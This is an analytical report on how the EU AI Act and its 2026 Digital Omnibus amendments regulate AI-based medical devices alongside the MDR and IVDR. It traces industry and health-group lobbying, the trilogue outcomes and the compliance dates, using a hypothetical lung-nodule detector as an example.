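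In practice, the MDR and the AI Act differ in what the notified body examines. Suppose a lung-nodule detector was trained mostly on scans of men. Under the MDR, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence for the patients the device is intended for, so a study might show that the detector misses more nodules in women. But the study would need to include enough women and report their results separately, since a good average can hide a poor result for one group. Under the AI Act, the notified body would also check whether the training scans were representative, and could notice that too few were of women.

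CPME cited a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues as evidence of this risk. The study found that algorithms underdiagnosed disease in the chest X-rays of under-served patients.

BVMed accepted that developers should remove bias as far as possible, but argued that bias alone should not rule out a device that reliably detects heart attacks or Alzheimer's disease. Withdrawing an imperfect detector could indeed leave every group of patients worse off, but a manufacturer can only know that a device is reliable for each group by testing it on each group.

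COCIR, which had called device law adequate in 2020, later conceded in its infographic that the AI Act "fills a gap on data and data governance". CPME's *Open joint letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) said that, even according to guidance within the sector, the sector's rules did not explicitly address AI-specific risks.

The two sides debated fundamental rights less. The MDR is mainly about health and safety, and COCIR relied on the GDPR for much of the rest. BEUC considered the GDPR insufficient, partly because its right to contest automated decisions applies only in certain situations. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a patient would generally not have it when a radiologist makes the final diagnosis.

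Article 67 of the proposal let authorities act against an AI system that complied with the Act but still endangered health or fundamental rights. BVMed argued that device law requires authorities to weigh a device's risk against the harm to patients who would lose it, and that Article 67 did not. In theory, an authority could have recalled a useful diagnostic tool over a breach of data protection law. This was a good reason to add a balancing test to Article 67, but not to leave fundamental rights out of the assessment before sale.

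Once COCIR had conceded that some rules were missing, the remaining disagreement was mostly about where to put them. Writing them into the MDR would have given manufacturers one law with one set of definitions. But the EU would have had to reopen device law, with no guarantee of when it would finish, whereas Section A applied the requirements directly.

### Signs of influence

Position papers show what a group wanted, but not whether any legislator acted on it. Similar wording in a legislative text is better evidence of influence, though it can mislead. The closest match is MedTech Europe's "deemed to be fulfilled" request, which Parliament adopted in almost the same words six months later. An MEP may have taken the sentence from MedTech Europe, or MedTech Europe may have been backing wording that was already circulating in Parliament, where MEPs had tabled thousands of amendments by the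 summer of 2022. Parliament also added a sentence about incorporating the missing requirements into device law, which MedTech Europe had not requested.

Health groups also appear to have had some successes. CPME and BEUC asked in 2021 for insurance to be added to Annex III, and van Oirschot and Ooms suggested adding triage in February 2022. The draft report by the co-rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, included both in April 2022. The earlier requests may have influenced the report, but several groups wanted the insurance entry, and the co-rapporteurs could have arrived at either idea on their own.

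The joint healthcare letter came too late to affect Parliament's position, so it could only have influenced the trilogues. Health Action International's voting advice concerned compromises that MEPs had already negotiated, so it could at most have affected the votes on them.

Since 2019, Parliament has required rapporteurs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. These entries can show that a group had access to a negotiator, but they give little more than the date, the participants and the subject. To trace a sentence of the Act to a particular group, a researcher would need drafts or correspondence from the office that proposed that wording.

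## What did the 2024 law decide, and why did devices get until 2027?

The 2024 law kept medical devices in Section A and gave their manufacturers until 2 August 2027 to comply, a year longer than providers of Annex III systems. Manufacturers may merge their AI paperwork into their device files, but complying with device law alone does not satisfy the AI Act. The recitals do not explain the extra year. In July 2026 the EU postponed the date to August 2028, and a pending proposal would move devices to Section B.

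### From the first trilogue to the final votes

Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened the trilogues on 14 June 2023, straight after Parliament voted on its position. They met again on 18 July, 2 and 3 October, and 24 October. A Council note of 24 November sets out what they had settled by then, with each institution's text next to the draft agreement.

Overlap with device law was one of the easier questions. At the second and third trilogues, the negotiators provisionally agreed on Article 8, where Parliament had put its rule on overlap, and on most other requirements for high-risk systems. They did not agree on how to classify systems as high-risk until the fourth trilogue, and the exceptions they added to the classification rules applied only to systems listed in Annex III. A listed system would not count as high-risk if, for example, it performed only a "narrow procedural task".

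For products, the negotiators went back to the Commission's two conditions, dropping the Council's ambiguous wording on components and Parliament's limit to assessments related to health and safety.

The Council's note listed twelve topics for the fifth trilogue, including foundation models, banned practices and exceptions for the police, but not overlap with product law. One topic was "entry into force", so the start dates were still open less than two weeks before the negotiators met on 6 December. They reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023.

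Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Parliament's Legislative Observatory. The Council adopted it on 21 May. The EU published it on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The MDR and IVDR stayed at points 11 and 12 of Section A, but the annex containing them was renumbered from II to I. The Commission's definition of AI had relied on a list of AI techniques in the original Annex I. The legislators replaced that definition with a self-contained one in Article 3(1) and dropped the list. A new list of criminal offences became Annex II, so Annex III kept its number.

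### How the "deemed to be fulfilled" request ended

In the draft agreement of November 2023, the negotiators replaced Parliament's "deemed to be fulfilled" rule with what became Article 8(2), which makes providers responsible for complying fully with all applicable requirements. It also lets them integrate the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures and files they already have under their sector's law.

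The manufacturer of a lung-nodule detector, for example, can reuse its MDR risk file, but must add whatever Article 9 of the AI Act requires and the MDR does not, such as an analysis of risks to fundamental rights. This saves paperwork and duplicate tests, but the manufacturer must still meet every requirement. Because Article 8(2) waives no requirements, it also avoids the problem of who would decide whether device law already addressed one.

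Recital 64 suggests why the negotiators chose this solution. It states that products such as medical devices may present risks that sector law does not address, because that law does not deal with risks specific to AI. If so, complying with device law would already have met few of the AI Act's requirements. Industry disputed this point, and the recital contains no analysis of the MDR to support it.

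Parliament's plan to incorporate missing requirements into device law disappeared too. Other wording did better:

| Earlier wording | Source | In the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Shared risk and quality management | Council and Parliament | Kept, in Articles 9(10) and 17(3) |
| Data free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Council | Kept, in Article 10(3) |
| Respect for device law's benefit-risk assessment | Council, recital 63 | Dropped |
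| MDR rule on translated or repackaged devices | Council, recital 54a | Kept, in recital 84 |
| Access to the trained model instead of source code for notified bodies | Parliament | Kept, in Annex VII |
| Emergency patient triage in Annex III | Parliament | Kept |
| Right to an explanation | Parliament | Kept, but only for Annex III systems |

Only the less important of the Council's two device recitals survived. Recital 124 keeps the Commission's sentence on the logic and structure of the sector's assessment, but leaves out the Council's passage on benefit and risk. A manufacturer can still argue that a benefit to patients makes a remaining risk "acceptable" under Article 9, but can no longer cite a recital to support that argument.

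Patients also have no right to an explanation under Article 86 when a device, such as the nodule detector, is high-risk only under Article 6(1), because Article 86 limits that right to Annex III systems.

The law partly met BVMed's complaint about double supervision. Under Article 74(3), the authority that supervises devices normally also supervises the AI in them. Under Article 73(10), which goes back to the Commission's proposal, device makers must report a serious incident under the AI Act only if it is a breach of fundamental rights law. They report other serious incidents under device law.

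### The single assessment

Article 43(3) kept the Commission's single procedure, including the condition that the authorities check a notified body's independence and competence in AI. Because this check would take place when they designated the body under device law, device notified bodies seemed not to need a separate designation under the AI Act, which was the outcome Team-NB had wanted.

### Why August 2027?

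Article 113 set 2 August 2026 as the general start date, but Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" would apply from 2 August 2027. None of the three institutions had given products a separate date in its own text.

| Text | Annex III systems | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Council, 2022 | 36 months | 36 months |
| Parliament, 2023 | 24 months | 24 months |
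| Law of 2024 | 24 months (August 2026) | 36 months (August 2027) |
| Amendment of 2026 | 40 months (December 2027) | 48 months (August 2028) |

Recital 179 explains why the bans, the provisions on notified bodies and the rules for general-purpose models start early. It does not mention the later date for products, so the reason has to be inferred.

The simplest explanation is a compromise in which Annex III systems got Parliament's period and products got the Council's longer one. Products probably got more time because their manufacturers depend more on other people's preparations. A device maker needs a notified body with proven competence in AI, and technical standards that fit those it already uses. The provisions on notified bodies applied from 2 August 2025, so the extra year gave these bodies two years to qualify instead of one.

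Device makers were also still moving their older products to the MDR, which may have strengthened the case for the extra year. But the extra year covered every product under Article 6(1), including toys and lifts, so it was not a concession to device makers alone.

Two years later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the dates, gave a limited official explanation. Recital 40 states that the gap between the dates for Annex III systems and products is consistent with the original one and is meant to give the necessary time for adaptation. That reason would justify any transition period, so it doesn't explain why products needed a longer one.

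### What the dates meant for a nodule detector and a triage system

Article 111(2) of the 2024 law exempted high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly from that date. A manufacturer that first sold a nodule detector in 2025, for example, could have kept selling it unchanged without complying with the Act. CPME's proposal to end this exemption had failed.

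Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that also requires a new assessment. Correcting a display error probably wouldn't count, but retraining the model on new scans might.

A detector first sold in September 2027 would have had to meet both laws from the start. If it was first sold in March 2027, the manufacturer would have had no high-risk duties at the time of sale, because Article 6(1) did not yet apply. But the detector would have missed the August 2026 cut-off for existing systems, so Article 111(2), read literally, gave it no protection once Article 6(1) started to apply five months later. The legislators may have overlooked this case when they gave products a later date.

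Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The Act does not define "public authorities", so it is unclear whether this deadline covers a detector made for public hospitals.

Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is on the Annex III list, so under the 2024 law its provider would have had to comply from 2 August 2026. The provider would generally assess the system without a notified body. A public hospital would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the software. In November 2023 the Council's presidency had called some form of this assessment "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament, but proposed a lighter version. If the triage software was also a class IIa device, it was high-risk both as a listed use and as a medical device. The 2024 law did not specify whether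 the 2026 or 2027 date applied in that case, though on a literal reading the Annex III duties came first.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

By late 2025 the AI standards and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would postpone the high-risk requirements. The proposal left devices in Section A and included a simpler way to designate their notified bodies.

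Parliament wanted to move devices to Section B. Its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a set of amendments adopted on 26 March, deleted the Commission's recital on designating notified bodies for Section A products. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe welcomed Parliament's direction and argued that safeguards such as human oversight and logging would remain as part of the MDR and IVDR assessment.

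Parliament did not get what it wanted on devices. The deal negotiators reached on the night of 6 to 7 May 2026 moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany and made clear that the association had wanted a different outcome for devices.

Parliament endorsed the deal on 16 June, according to *EU AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

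For devices, the high-risk requirements now start on 2 August 2028. The new Article 111(2) also closes the gap for products first sold between the two old dates. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a detector before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until the design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch before the deadline and put off improvements, which may not be good for patients.

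Article 2(13) revives part of the idea behind "deemed to be fulfilled". By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are secondary rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These will specify which AI requirements can be limited because a Section A law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission will decide what overlaps, a question that Parliament had left open in 2023. How much device makers gain is uncertain, because the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. Recital 37 also describes the AI Act as complementing the sector laws "without duplicating them", and if the Commission takes that literally, it will find little to limit.

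The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. A feature that sorts a CT scanner's worklist for efficiency would not meet that test, but it could still be a safety component if its failure endangered patients, for instance by delaying an urgent scan. The change does not affect stand-alone software such as the nodule detector, which is a product in its own right.

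Under Recital 43, only bodies designated under the AI Act can carry out its assessments, which is less favourable to device notified bodies than the 2024 wording seemed to be. In return, they can make a single application for both designations where device law provides for one. Recital 18 also lets existing device notified bodies assess AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the device requirements start, so it mainly helps manufacturers who seek an early assessment.

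### The proposal to move devices to Section B

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after proposing the Omnibus, the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported that the proposal would also amend the AI Act to move both regulations to Section B. AI devices are subject to the high-risk regime for now, and the law firm Taylor Wessing considered this settled after the May 2026 deal, but the proposal would reverse it.

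Supporters want manufacturers to have one law to follow. MedTech Europe (2026) argued that writing the AI requirements into the MDR and IVDR would avoid overlapping obligations while maintaining high standards. Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi defended the wider revision of device law as a way to cut red tape without weakening patient safety (EU Reporter, *‘Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety’*). The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also welcomed the simplification, by 191 votes to none with 4 abstentions (EESC, 2026).

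The AI amendment is only a small part of that revision, so support for the whole revision is weak evidence of support for the move. MedTech Europe, for example, also strongly backs replacing five-year certificates with open-ended ones that are reviewed periodically.

Opponents fear that the requirements would be lost in the process. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "sector exit" from the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform. Some of its members are notified bodies and have a commercial interest in AI assessments. But in its 2026 letter, CPME, the doctors' association, had voiced a similar concern about gaps in device law.

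Both sides say they want AI safeguards for devices, so the effect of the move depends largely on what the EU would add to device law and when. For machinery, the legislators required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the sector's law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If devices had a similar deadline, the move would mostly change which law contains manufacturers' duties. Otherwise, manufacturers could go for years with no AI-specific requirements beyond those already in device law.

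The proposal was still pending in early December 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. The Council must also agree. Unless the change takes effect before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to devices from that date.
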